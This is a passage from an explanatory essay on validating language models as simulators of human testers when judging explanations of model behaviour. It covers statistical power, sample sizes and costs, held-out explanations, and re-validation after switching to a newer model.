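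She can also give the simulator the guard's explanation and ask it to predict the hunter. The simulator's accuracy should fall in situations where the two would act differently. If it doesn't, the simulator isn't using the explanation. Chen, Zhong and others ran a similar check in 2023 by making models justify answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so their test could at least detect a very bad explanation.

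The researcher should also set a maximum length for explanations before she starts. Otherwise, the simulator may favour explanations that no one will finish reading, such as the 520 weights in the basketball game.

Even with these precautions, she should trust only large differences. If people would be right 65% of the time without an explanation, a study would need about 8,800 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Simulators can cheaply produce rankings based on gaps that small, but hardly anyone could afford to check those rankings with people.

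To validate a language model as a simulator of human testers, researchers need to have people and the model answer the same questions with the same explanations. The people should resemble the intended users, because a model that matches crowd workers may not match doctors. Researchers should then compare how much each explanation improves people's predictions and the model's, relative to giving no explanation. The model could agree with people on most questions and still benefit from different explanations, so agreement on individual answers is not enough.

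The comparison also needs enough explanations. With five, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but with ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be enough. Testing ten explanations and a condition with no explanation would take nearly 3,600 answers from people, if each condition needs the 326 calculated earlier for a ten-point gain. That would cost roughly £1,100 at Towers and colleagues' rate, or more after allowing for the correlation between answers from the same tester. A single validation study is therefore affordable, and many later projects could use the result.

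Researchers should hold back some of the explanations while setting up the simulator. They can word its instructions in many ways, and in the work on ConSim's limitations, reorganising the instructions changed the scores significantly for nine of the ten types of prompt. A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one that best matches her human results has to check it on the explanations she held back.

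Screening can also reject an explanation that would have helped people. Researchers won't notice this mistake if they show human testers only the explanations that pass, so they should include a few rejected ones, chosen at random. They should also repeat part of the validation whenever they switch to a newer language model, because it may be able to do more of the task without the explanations.
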